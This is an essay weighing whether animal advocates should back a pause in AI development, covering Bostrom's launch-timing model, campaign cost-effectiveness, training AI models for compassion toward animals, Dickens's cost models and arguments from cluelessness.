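Barnett thinks that concern for the people alive today is a reason against delay. He considers a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, to lower the risk by one percentage point. That assumption overstates the benefit of AI, since even excellent medicine would take time to reach everyone. The commenter he was answering agreed that, if future people don't count, a pause is not worthwhile unless it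 cuts the risk by about one percentage point a year, but expected a real pause to cut it by more.

The 680 million that Barnett counts are all people. Over the same ten years, farms would slaughter about 800 billion land animals, more than a thousand for each of those people. Anyone who objects to speciesism should include the number of these animals, multiplied by q, in the harm from delay.

His point about AI civilisations also matters for animals, because most of the benefit in Dickens's estimates comes from avoiding extinction. If the AIs that replaced people and animals had good lives, those worlds would be much better than Dickens assumes, and a pause would gain less by preventing them. This argument only works for someone who gives moral weight to digital minds. An advocate who counts only animals would judge the absence of animals in those worlds by how good or bad their lives would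 otherwise have been.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine gave everyone the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once, with a risk x of killing everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if

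(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97 per cent risk. This model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching, while in reality people could wait for the technology to become safer. In his next model, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the wait is a little over nine years. The formula favours an early launch when safety progress is either very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

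Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions, such as people's aversion to risking the years they already have. He also assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. His rough advice is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He thinks the best date is earlier if the worst-off people get extra weight, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

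Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Another critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live longer without superintelligence, although Bostrom admits that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. Similarly, farmed animals would lose much less from a pause if cultivated meat became cheap without transformative AI.

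A view that includes future generations can give very different results. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be best on such a view if they make extinction less likely. He had planned to analyse this too, but says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he may never do so. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk of launching with the risk of another catastrophe while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent, which is still far below 97 per cent, could be a rational gamble for humanity.

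### When those who would gain are not yet born

Bostrom's argument works because the people who wait for the cure are the ones who later receive it. Most farmed animals don't live long enough for that. A chicken raised for meat lives about six weeks and a pig about six months. If the AI that could end factory farming is even a year away, nearly all the chickens and pigs now on farms will die before it arrives, with or without a pause. Some dairy cows and breeding animals live longer, but they are a small minority. If only animals alive today count, then a pause would do them almost no harm.

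The animals who would suffer during a pause haven't been born yet, and if AI ended animal farming by replacing meat, most of them never would be. Earlier AI would prevent their births rather than improve their lives. To count this as a benefit, an advocate has to believe that preventing a miserable life is good even though the animal never exists to benefit. Elmore, whose views on digital minds rest on a similar belief, would presumably agree. The advocate also has to think that the lives are bad enough to be worth preventing, which is easier to believe of a hen in a battery cage than of a cow on good pasture.

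Bostrom can set distant generations aside because he counts only people who already exist. An advocate who worries about delay can't restrict the count to living animals, because almost all the animals harmed by a delay haven't been born yet. Somebody who cares about a chicken that will hatch in 2031 has little reason to ignore one that might hatch in 2231. I think this is the biggest weakness in the argument as a case against a pause.

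 It brings the long-run future back in, and that is where supporters of a pause expect most of the benefit.

An advocate could still give the distant future less weight by using a small D, because forecasts about it are so unreliable. That unreliability doesn't make the later chicken's suffering matter less.

Bostrom's point about the worst-off doesn't affect the break-even formula if the extra weight applies equally to caged hens and to the animals in a bad long-run future, because the weight then cancels out, as C does. Caged hens are surely among the worst-off beings, so giving them extra weight makes delay look worse. But the animals in a bad long-run future would be just as badly off and would deserve the same extra weight.

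### How supporters of a pause can reply

Supporters of a pause can say that a few years matter very little compared with the long run. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that people who care about the long-term future should care about all sentient beings in it. They warn that indifference to animals could lead people to use them in greater numbers and in worse ways. If such use could continue for a million years, a five-year pause with q = 0.5 needs to improve the odds by only 0.00025 percentage points.

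A pause may still fail to clear this low bar, because D could be negative, and a long future would then magnify the damage. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident that a pause would improve the odds by one percentage point, and 49 per cent confident that it would worsen them by the same amount. On average, D is then only 0.02 points, and the five-year pause breaks even only if the bad future would last 12,500 years. The reply therefore needs evidence that a pause would make things better for animals, which the size of the future doesn't provide.

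Supporters can also point out that a pause could be short. With q = 0.5 and N = 50, a six-month pause has to improve the odds by only half a percentage point. But a shorter pause also leaves less time to improve them, so it makes more sense to judge each year separately. Another year is worth the wait if it raises the chance of avoiding the bad future by more than q/N, which here is one percentage point. If the early years achieve the most, as Dickens expects of research into new plans, a pause could be worth starting and still go on too long. An open-ended halt like the one PauseAI proposes carries that risk. With the same q and N, a century-long halt would have to improve the odds by 100 percentage points, which is impossible because the chance of a bad future was only 50 per cent to begin with.

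Others may not accept that a pause harms anyone by delaying a benefit. In a discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Another answered that a government enforcing a pause is more like someone stopping an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. Farmers and slaughterhouse workers confine and kill the animals on farms, and a pause wouldn't force them to continue. Someone who thinks that causing suffering is much worse than failing to prevent it could therefore give the delay less weight than it has in the formula.

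Finally, some people refuse to trade present suffering for speculative future gains. This view could count against a pause, which would allow years of additional factory farming for a slightly better chance of a good outcome in the distant future. But the claim that AI will end factory farming is also speculative, and rushing AI development would risk a catastrophe for people and animals. An advocate with this view might reasonably distrust both forecasts and prefer work that can help animals within the next few years.

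## The case for spending the effort on something else

An advocate who distrusts forecasts about AI can still help animals this year. Campaign groups persuade supermarkets to stop selling eggs from caged hens and teach farmers to kill shrimps less painfully, and the first animals to benefit will do so whatever happens with AI. In the inequality from the first section, this work belongs to A, the good that the same effort would do elsewhere. To justify the effort, a pause campaign has to do more good than this work, and more than several newer projects that, like a pause, aim to help animals after transformative AI arrives.

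### Campaigns that pay off soon

Two estimates give a rough idea of how large A is. *Cost effectiveness of Anima International Poland* covers five programmes of one campaign group, including campaigns to improve the welfare of hens and meat chickens, stop new factory farms and ban fur farming. It estimates that together they help about 136 animals per dollar, or 32 years of farmed animal life. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory*, a review of the charity of that name, estimates that a dollar helps about 48 birds when spent on getting companies to adopt better standards for meat chickens, and about eight hens when spent on cage-free campaigns. It describes both figures as highly uncertain.

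At 48 birds per dollar, a million dollars helps 48 million chickens, or about one for every 1,700 land animals that people slaughter in a year. The chickens still live on farms. If the reforms remove a third of their suffering, the million dollars does as much good as sparing one land animal in 5,000. Suppose a pause would do as much good as preventing a full year of these animals' suffering, after subtracting the harm from delay. A million dollars spent on a pause campaign would then have to raise the chance of a pause by more than one in 5,000 to be the better choice.

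Most of these benefits arrive over many years, and AI could cut them short. Anima International asked Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI, to advise animal advocates on this, and they spent two or three days on a review. They expect little about the world to be the same in 2035. A company that has promised to buy only cage-free eggs might not exist by then, or might ignore the promise. They recommend estimating, for each future year, the chance that a pledge still matters, multiplying that year's benefit by that chance, and adding up the results. They would count any benefit after AI has transformed the economy as roughly zero unless somebody has a specific reason to expect it to last.

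The Polish estimate already includes this kind of discount, with a median of 37 years before pledges stop being relevant. Vaintrob and West drew another curve that allows for AI, and its median is 9 years. They call their curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it.

The table shows roughly how the change affects the value of a pledge, measured as the expected number of years in which the pledge helps animals. For simplicity, the estimates use the same risk of the pledge becoming irrelevant every year.

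| Years before the pledge takes effect | Median of 37 years | Median of 9 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 53 | 13 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 44 | 6 |

Even a pledge that takes effect at once loses three quarters of its value, because most of that value lay in later decades. One that takes ten years to carry out loses 86 per cent. But a project that delivers all its benefit within the next two years keeps more than nine tenths of its value, even on the shorter curve. Jamie Harris, in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, so advocates who want quick results would have to change what they do. He suggests work such as the Shrimp Welfare Project's, which helps farmers adopt more humane slaughter methods. Yet of all the responses he lists, he is least optimistic about seeking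 quick results. He thinks that ending factory farming before transformative AI arrives matters far more than reducing suffering for a few years, and that a movement focused on quick results is less likely to end it.

One commenter thought Vaintrob and West discounted too steeply. In three of the six futures the commenter sketched for 2050, McDonald's still sells eggs and has no obvious reason to drop its cage-free policy. The reply was that advocates shouldn't assume a pledge keeps its full value, which is a weaker claim than predicting that McDonald's will break it. That seems right, but it supports only a partial discount. If those three futures have a combined chance of even 30 per cent, 30 per cent of the later benefit should stay in the estimate.

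Discounting doesn't automatically favour a pause campaign either. Even if it cut the whole Polish estimate to a fifth, a dollar would still buy about six years' worth of help for farmed animals. A pause campaign also takes years, and it achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives before it succeeds.

### Making AI models considerate of animals

Some advocates want to change the AI models themselves. They hope that if today's models learn to take animals into account, later, more powerful ones will too, either because companies keep the same training methods or because they train new models on the outputs of old ones. In September 2025, Dickens chose this as one of his four top project ideas in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*. People at AI companies had told him that getting a company to pay attention to animal welfare isn't too difficult, and that one leading company already used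 an animal welfare benchmark.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. Artūrs Kaņepājs and Constance Li worked on an early one about animals, AnimalHarmBench. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes another, ANIMA, which has 26 questions on topics such as farming, city planning and the treatment of unfamiliar species. A second AI model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 points, such as whether the answer mentions large harms to animals that the question left out. The score is the average across those points. Models score badly if they refuse to discuss animals or treat obviously non-sentient things as sentient. Nobody has yet checked whether the AI judge agrees with human experts.

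Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who run the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), used ANIMA to compare two ways of training a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. One used about 3,000 documents that another AI wrote in the style of institutional reports. The other used a similar number of questions paired with compassionate answers. For the documents, a program filled in a template with randomly chosen institutions, subjects and lines of reasoning. The template asserted that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The documents presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions and AI assistants simply have, and none of them told the model to care about animals.

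They then trained both models further on ordinary questions that had nothing to do with animals, since any company would do something similar before releasing a model. The scores were:

| Ordinary training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on documents worked far better at first, but nearly all of its advantage disappeared after further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list gains that survive later training among their contributions, but their results support this only up to 2,500 examples, and companies use vastly more than 5,000. The initial comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the model trained on documents saw about 27 times as much text about compassion.

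Other results are more encouraging. Documents that linked compassion to being an AI assistant raised scores more than documents about animal welfare in general. In that experiment, ordinary training on example answers greatly reduced the effect, but reinforcement learning, in which another model grades the answers, did not. Training on the documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and didn't measurably harm its general abilities or safety test performance.

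A company can also write concern for animals into its constitution, a document describing the values it wants its models to have. During training, the company rewards answers that fit the document, so a few words can affect a model's behaviour in many situations. In early 2026, the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models included the welfare of animals and all sentient beings in a list of values to weigh. Claude's scores on AnimalHarmBench rose significantly between versions 4.5 and 4.6. An animal advocate running his own tests at first credited the new line, but he later withdrew that claim and now thinks the improvement more likely came from Anthropic's general practice of teaching its models values. If he's right, advocates who try to get a sentence about animals into every company's constitution may be pursuing the wrong goal.

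CaML later compared the two approaches on an animal-harm benchmark. A model trained on documents scored 0.358 and a similar one trained with a constitution scored 0.305, a small but statistically significant difference. In February 2026 the group also launched a public leaderboard, Compassion Bench. According to *Make the future non human beings deserve usd5k in prizes*, it tracks how leading models treat animals, people and digital minds. In the announcement, CaML says it concentrates on training data because the usual methods applied late in training are fragile and have many known failures. The group's results suggest that training on documents early can be fragile too.

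None of these experiments tests whether concern for animals carries over from one generation of models to the next, which is the step the plan depends on. Vaintrob and West think companies may train future AI by completely different methods, or undo changes that annoy customers, such as making a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. They also doubt that an AI's values would matter much if it had to compete. A farmer who cares about animals still struggles to run a cruelty-free farm at a profit, and an AI system under similar pressure might do no better. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* notes that freely available models tend to match the leading ones after about eight months, and that anyone can customise them. If that continues, people could choose capable models that share their own values, whatever the big companies had taught theirs. The group thinks shaping AI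 values could have a moderate effect if a few companies instead pull further ahead of the open models.

The wrong values could also do harm. If an AI learned that farmed animals deserve good lives, it might keep open farms that would otherwise have closed. Partly for this reason, Vaintrob and West prefer general values to rules about hens. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* similarly proposes looking for the smallest set of values that would reliably lead an AI to build a good future for animals. Still, Vaintrob and West think more animal-friendly AI is probably good, and that people who are well placed to work on it may do something valuable. But they wouldn't move money to it from other promising projects without a better argument that the effects will last.

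### Joining the effort to make AI go well

The advocate who withdrew his claim about Claude made a broader proposal in an essay for the March 2026 debate on AGI and animals. He thinks transformative AI may be less than ten years away and will determine nearly everything that happens to animals once it arrives. He argues that animal advocates should therefore stop treating AI as a separate cause and join a "make AI go well" movement that includes animals from the start. He also wants them to give most of their money to projects with a convincing account of how they make AI go better for animals.

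He proposes that animal groups, which know how to pressure large companies into modest but real ethical commitments, use those skills to win safety commitments from AI companies. In return, alignment researchers would treat animals as part of their job. For example, he wants tests of harmful AI behaviour to include enough questions about animals that no model could score well while ignoring them. He also suggests that advocates treat AI as an audience for their campaigns. Models learn from what people publish, so a protest that changes no shopper's mind might still teach a future model that many people thought factory farming was wrong.

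He argues against assuming that animals will be fine. Suppose AI has a 70 per cent chance of going well for people and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of going well for animals too. The chance that it goes well for both is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. He thinks even a 10 per cent chance of disaster for animals in a world that is good for people would justify work specifically to help animals.

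Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI models are, had given him reasons to leave animals out of AI training. If animal advocates lobby companies to train their beliefs into AI, every other interest group may do the same, and most of them have more money and power. For a while this persuaded him that companies should teach models only general principles such as fairness and compassion. He partly changed his mind back after his own research found that models that give thoughtful answers to ethical questions often disregard the same concerns during practical tasks. He now thinks models also need training on realistic tasks that affect animals.

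*Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* (Xia, 2025) is about whether general AI safety work covers the futures that matter most to animals. Kevin Xia imagines a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 5 per cent chance of a future that is wonderful for everyone, and a 90 per cent chance of one that is acceptable for people. People who work on AI safety have little reason to worry about the acceptable futures, but factory farms might flourish in them. If all of that 90 per cent goes badly for animals, and both problems are equally easy to solve, preventing catastrophe is the better use of effort only if a catastrophe is more than 18 times as bad as one of those futures (90 divided by 5). The percentages are only an illustration, and Xia reaches no conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to a pause, which does nothing for animals in the 90 per cent if it only prevents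 catastrophe.

*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* takes the opposite view, that risks to humans will probably matter more in practice than risks specific to other animals. Anyone who agrees has a reason to join the general effort to reduce AI risk, and little reason to insist on animal-specific projects within it. That effort can include a pause, and Harris lists PauseAI among the grassroots groups that animal advocates could join. Campaigns for company commitments and for a pause may well need the same people.

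### Keeping options open

Advocates who can't tell which of these projects will matter could prepare to act later. Vaintrob and West recommend building flexible capacity, meaning money, skills and contacts that would be useful in many futures. They also suggest raising money from donors who have invested in AI, using AI in near-term animal work, and doing more exploratory research. Many ideas in this area have had less than a month of research in total, so a few more months might turn up something better.

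Vaintrob and West want somebody to keep watching for bad lock-ins in particular, meaning harmful arrangements that become hard to undo. For example, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, which keeps farming profitable even when demand falls. If a policy like that survived into an economy run largely by AI, it could keep animals on farms after people had stopped eating them. Vaintrob and West found no specific project ready to prevent this. They advise against building a mass movement around AI and animals, and against campaigns on precision livestock farming (the use of sensors, cameras and software to manage farmed animals), which would probably take years to produce results. They also don't recommend putting large sums into the field yet.

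Harris would like groups to hold larger financial reserves so that they can act quickly at a decisive moment without first persuading funders. He also relays an argument from Xia and Benjamin Hilton that advocacy might become cheaper per animal later, when people are richer and alternatives to meat cost less. Harris isn't sure he agrees, because now may be an unusually good time to influence the future.

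Savings are useful only if the moment to use them comes while people can still influence events. Dickens thinks much of the capacity groups are building will stop being useful. Training staff to use AI becomes less useful as AI gets easier to work with, and a movement won't need human campaigners or policy experts once AI does those jobs better. Money and good relationships with AI companies probably last longer than skills, but nobody knows whether they would last after superintelligence arrives.

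### What Dickens's cost models show

Dickens has two relevant results, both based on rough guesses. The more detailed one comes from *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (2026), which compares a dollar spent on aligning superintelligence with animal welfare to a dollar spent on solving alignment in general. Work on the animal problem only helps if somebody also solves the general one and the resulting AI wouldn't have been good for animals anyway. But the animal problem is probably cheaper to solve, almost nobody has worked on it, and early funding may attract more.

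| Input | Dickens's estimate | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that someone solves alignment | 12% | 0.12 |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 | 12.1 |
| Total spending that each early dollar leads to | $1 to $10 | 4.0 |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% | 0.7 |
| How bad a bad future is, if a good one is worth 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.04 |

The averages for the ranges assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the first three inputs by the 30 per cent chance that aligned AI isn't good for animals by default gives the progress that a dollar makes on the animal problem, relative to a dollar on alignment:

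12.1 × 4.0 × 0.12 × 0.3 ≈ 1.7

Comparing the benefits to animals requires adjusting this number for how much each kind of success is worth. Solving the animal problem turns a bad future into a good one, a gain of 1.04. Solving alignment alone leads to a good future 70 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.04, or 0.69. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.04/0.69 gives about 2.6. Dickens's own simulation gives 2.7, with a 90 per cent range from 0.34 to 7.9.

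Small changes to the inputs can reverse this. If early money attracts no further money, general alignment work becomes about 1.5 times as good for animals as work on the animal problem. The result is almost the same if aligned AI has a 90 per cent chance of being good for animals by default. But if that chance is only 50 per cent, work on the animal problem is more than six times as good. Dickens is unsure of this chance, and writes in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* that if AI ends up solving alignment, he can't predict whether the solution will be good for animals.

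Dickens's most important guess is how bad the bad future would be. He assumes that a good future would be designed for happiness, while a bad one would merely contain some suffering. He admits that someone could reasonably assume the bad future is a hundred times as bad as the good one is good. But once it is more than about 2.3 times as bad (0.7 divided by 0.3), general alignment work makes things worse for animals on average, because misaligned AI counts as neutral for them in his model. A pause that only solved alignment would then be bad for animals too.

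The model doesn't include pause advocacy. Dickens already believed that pause advocacy was better than additional alignment research, but wasn't sure how it compared with work on the animal problem. The model's results suggested that working on the animal problem is not dramatically better than working on alignment, so he concluded "by the transitive property" that pause advocacy is also better than working on the animal problem.

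That doesn't quite follow. Even if a pause campaign and work on the animal problem both beat alignment research, either could be the better of the two. On Dickens's numbers, a pause campaign comes out ahead only if it is more than 2.7 times as good for animals as alignment research, or more than six times as good if aligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of being good for animals by default. He may well believe a pause campaign is that good, but he gives no estimate, and he calls the model only a weak reason to change one's mind.

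Dickens's other comparison shows a much larger gap. He estimates that efforts to make AI models more animal-friendly are 100 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as conventional animal advocacy. He reasons that persuading one person to go vegan helps many animals soon but hardly changes what society will value in the distant future, while a well-aimed effort could change the values of the AI that shapes that future. In a 2016 calculation, however, he found that ordinary advocacy was better than advertising aimed at AI developers if advocacy's values spread into the far future. He considers those numbers out of date, but they show that the comparison depends heavily on whether changes in public attitudes last.

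At the Polish rate of 32 animal-years per dollar, a million dollars of conventional campaigning helps for 32 million animal-years, so work on AI values would need to achieve 3.2 billion to be a hundred times as effective. Suppose that the values of future AI decided how 100 billion animals live for 1,000 years. The million dollars would then have to raise the chance of a good outcome by about one in 31,000. If people could revise those values after ten years, the increase would have to be about one in 300. If there were also only a 1 per cent chance that what today's models learn carries over to the ones that matter, both increases would have to be a hundred times larger. In the ten-year case that is 32 percentage points, which no campaign of that size could plausibly achieve. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that most of the effect vanished after a few thousand training examples, which is a reason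 to take the 1 per cent figure seriously.

### Whether a pause competes with the other projects

Supporters of a pause can reply, as Dickens does, that it would give all these projects more time. His cost model supports this reply, though he doesn't use it this way. In that model, the value of work on the animal problem is proportional to the chance that someone solves alignment, so if a pause raised that chance from 12 to 24 per cent, every dollar spent on the animal problem would do twice as much good.

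But the value of a campaign depends on how much it changes the odds of a pause. Suppose that everyone's other projects would be worth 100 units without a pause and 200 with one. A campaign that raises the chance of a pause by one in a thousand adds a tenth of a unit through its effect on those projects. If the same money could have produced one unit when spent on direct work, the campaign needs other benefits, such as a lower risk of extinction, to make up the remaining nine tenths. In the inequality, G already includes the extra value of the other projects, so it should not be counted again.

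The reply would be stronger if more work stood to benefit from a pause. With 1,000 units of other projects instead of 100, the same campaign would break even on this effect alone. At present the field has less than 5 per cent of the resources that go to AI safety, according to the summary of Dickens's 2025 report. If every animal advocate interested in AI campaigned for a pause and won, hardly anyone would be ready to use the extra time.

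A pause would help some of the projects more than others. Exploratory research would benefit most obviously, since its main problem is that transformative AI may arrive before it finishes. Corporate pledges would stay relevant for longer, but only because the farms they regulate would also stay open longer. The extra years of pledges would reduce the harm from delay, so they can't be counted as a separate gain.

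A pause could even hinder efforts to make AI models care more about animals. The temporary ban on fine-tuning in the Sanders and Casar bill would stop Anthropic from training its largest models to do so, though CaML could continue its experiments on small ones. Advocates who want both a pause and this kind of training would need to ask for an exemption.

The choice also depends on who is making it. A campaigner who is months away from a cage-free agreement with a large supermarket has a high A and should probably finish that campaign. A campaigner who is good at organising protests but knows nothing about machine learning has a much lower A if the alternative is building benchmarks, and pause groups could use those organising skills immediately.

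## The case that nobody can tell whether a pause helps

Dickens and the advocates who worry about delay disagree about whether a pause would help animals, but both think they can estimate the answer. Some writers on AI and animals doubt that anyone can, because they think nobody has good enough reasons to say whether a pause would help or harm animals. They don't claim that a pause would do nothing, or that it is exactly as likely to help as to harm. In their view, G in the inequality might be large and positive or large and negative, and no estimate of it is reliable enough to act on.

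Philosophers call this cluelessness. It differs from the uncertainty that comes with every action. Leaving for work a minute late might change which strangers meet and which children are born, but nobody has a reason to expect those changes to be bad rather than good, so people can ignore them. There are specific reasons both for and against a pause. It might stop AI from killing every animal, but it might also preserve the civilisation that built factory farms. These reasons don't neatly cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

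### Two tests for a pause

Jo_ assumes that good projects are hard to find. A footnote to *Animals in AI-transformed futures* justifies this with two tests from Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how to do good under deep uncertainty. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni credits the idea to Anni Leskelä. Both tests concern a target variable, which is whatever a project tries to change.

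- A project has outcome robustness if changing the target variable in the intended direction would do more good than harm.
- It has implementation robustness if it would really change the variable in that direction, without side effects that might outweigh the benefit.

A pause would most obviously aim to lower the chance that misaligned AI takes over, since avoiding extinction accounts for most of the benefit in Dickens's figures. Lowering that chance may not have outcome robustness. DiGiovanni's own example of a failure is the choice between humans and misaligned AI settling space, because each category covers so many different futures. Jo_ also found that choice unclear.

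One alternative for campaigners is to increase how much people care about animals by the time transformative AI arrives. But Jo_ warns that partial concern could be awful for most animals, for example if people who sympathise only with cows switch from beef to smaller animals.

It is also doubtful that campaigning for a pause would reliably achieve its aim. A campaign might fail to bring about a pause, or bring about one that makes AI more dangerous by changing who develops it. DiGiovanni warns that AI safety work in general could make companies complacent, or raise the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war between great powers.

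A simple calculation, which is not DiGiovanni's, shows how these doubts combine. Let a be the chance that a lower risk of AI takeover is good for animals, and b the chance that a campaign lowers the risk rather than raising it. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, and a and b are independent, the campaign's expected benefit, as a share of the full effect, is

(2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, this is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. A campaigner who is fairly optimistic on both points can expect only 8 per cent of the full benefit. If a is 0.4 instead, the result is −0.08, and the campaign does harm on average.

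### Buhler's argument about survival

Jim Buhler applied this kind of doubt to AI safety work in the March 2026 debate on AGI and animals. He voted 0 per cent for the claim that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. He meant only that nobody should rely on the claim, not that he expected disaster. In *Best of*, the forum's editors called his post an example of "equipollence", the sceptic's skill of balancing arguments until neither side prevails.

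Buhler counts restraining AI development as AI safety work, and thinks the main effect of most such work is probably to make human extinction or disempowerment less likely. Animal farming depends on humans having power, so it would almost certainly end if misaligned AI took that power away. Preventing a takeover therefore means more suffering on farms, even if people later abolish them. It is good for animals overall only if it also helps wild animals enough to outweigh that suffering. Buhler considers four ways that could happen.

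| How human survival might help wild animals | Why Buhler doesn't rely on it |
| --- | --- |
| People create huge numbers of happy animals on other planets | People who wanted to create good lives would more likely create humans or digital minds |
| People prevent a takeover that would have wiped out wild animals with good lives | Many who study the ethics of wild animals think most of them would be better off unborn |
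| People deliberately improve life in nature | Few people may want to do this on a large scale, and it could easily backfire |
| People reduce wild populations by accident, which prevents bad lives | Past declines may not continue, and people might take wildlife to other planets |

Buhler considers the argument about accidentally reducing wild populations the most popular of these. One defender puts the chance that it's right at about 65 per cent. Buhler sees no reason to prefer that estimate to 37 per cent, which would reverse the conclusion.

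Even if wild animals benefit, Buhler thinks their huge numbers don't settle the question. A takeover would relieve all the suffering on farms, while people would probably relieve only a small part of the suffering in nature. But soil arthropods are so numerous that, if a mite counted as much as a chicken, people could match the relief on farms by helping only about one in a hundred million of them. By the same crude arithmetic, harming one in a hundred million would double the damage done by farming. Counting tiny animals makes the stakes much larger, but it doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad.

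Buhler and Dickens largely agree that the main effect of a pause would be to make human survival more likely. They disagree about whether that is good for animals. Buhler doesn't conclude that it's bad, but an advocate who accepted his argument and cared only about farmed animals would have to, because he is confident that farmed animals would be worse off.

### Concrete reasons and vast stakes

Vaintrob and West judge every long-run project by the rule they use for cage-free pledges. They assign roughly no weight to an effect on a world transformed by AI unless somebody can give a concrete reason to expect it. They would look for turning points that people can influence and whose results would last and be predictably good or bad for animals.

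Extinction would be permanent, and people may be able to influence whether it happens. But Vaintrob and West list as an open question whether animals would be better or worse off after an AI takeover. They didn't assess a pause, because they set aside projects that aren't focused on animals. They do say some of those projects may help animals more in the long run.

Vaintrob and West also argue that vast stakes can't make up for a tiny chance of success. Even if future factory farms could hold enormous numbers of animals, they say, a slight chance of influencing those farms doesn't matter more than helping hens today, because without a specific reason to expect success, the effort could just as easily make things worse. DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, adds that people's intuitions probably can't distinguish a chance of 0.001 from one of 0.0001.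 With a million-year future at stake, the improvement a pause needed to break even was far smaller than the difference between those two numbers, so nobody could tell it from an equally small deterioration.

Still, treating unknown effects as zero is hard to justify. DiGiovanni argues that people can't assume that considerations they haven't thought of will cancel out, because new considerations have reversed conclusions about animals before. For example, reducing cattle farming might increase suffering by leaving more land for wild insects.

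### Using a range of probabilities

DiGiovanni makes a more general version of this case, known as the unawareness argument. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, a call for essays criticising the argument, he claims that the evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to justify any judgement about which action does more good, if everyone affected counts equally. On this approach, people use all the probabilities that seem reasonable instead of a single best guess, and prefer one action to another only if it does better under every one of them.

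Suppose any value of a from 0.4 to 0.7 seems reasonable, and b is still 0.7. The campaign's expected benefit then ranges from −0.08 to +0.16 of the full effect. This range includes zero, so nobody can say whether campaigning is better than doing nothing.

The contest drew 76 essays in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, gave prizes but didn't significantly change their minds. The winner, Elliott Thornley, proposed ruling out actions that aren't best on any reasonable set of probabilities, then choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one set. That wouldn't settle the dispute over a pause, because campaigning for a pause and opposing it could each be best on some set. One judge similarly noted in *Results* that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of probabilities but terrible on another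 set that favours leaving to push for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an action. One of his formulas divides the difference between two ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. In the example, the campaign's range has a midpoint of 0.04 and a half-width of 0.12, and doing nothing is worth exactly zero, so the result is 0.04/0.12, or one third. This weakly favours the campaign; a result of 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlap. But a judge objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If a could be as low as 0.3, the campaign's range would run from −0.16 to +0.16, and the preference would disappear.

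### Whether the doubt goes too far

Cluelessness would be absurd if it applied to every decision. In a discussion of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper "Maximal Cluelessness", a commenter called Halstead pointed out that similar arguments apply to his self-interest, yet he still wasn't going to walk into the road without looking. A sceptic can answer that people have plenty of experience with roads but none of animals' lives after transformative AI.

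A better objection is that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* points out that cluelessness is the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigated. Buhler shows that today's estimates are weak, but that doesn't prove that better ones are impossible, especially when so few people have tried to make them.

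*The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests testing the sceptic's claim by starting with a button that would certainly prevent a catastrophe, then adding uncertainties and possible side effects one at a time. For a pause, the first button could delay AI for a year and be certain to prevent an AI from torturing every animal forever. Almost everyone would press it. A sceptic should then be able to say roughly which complication makes the choice arbitrary.

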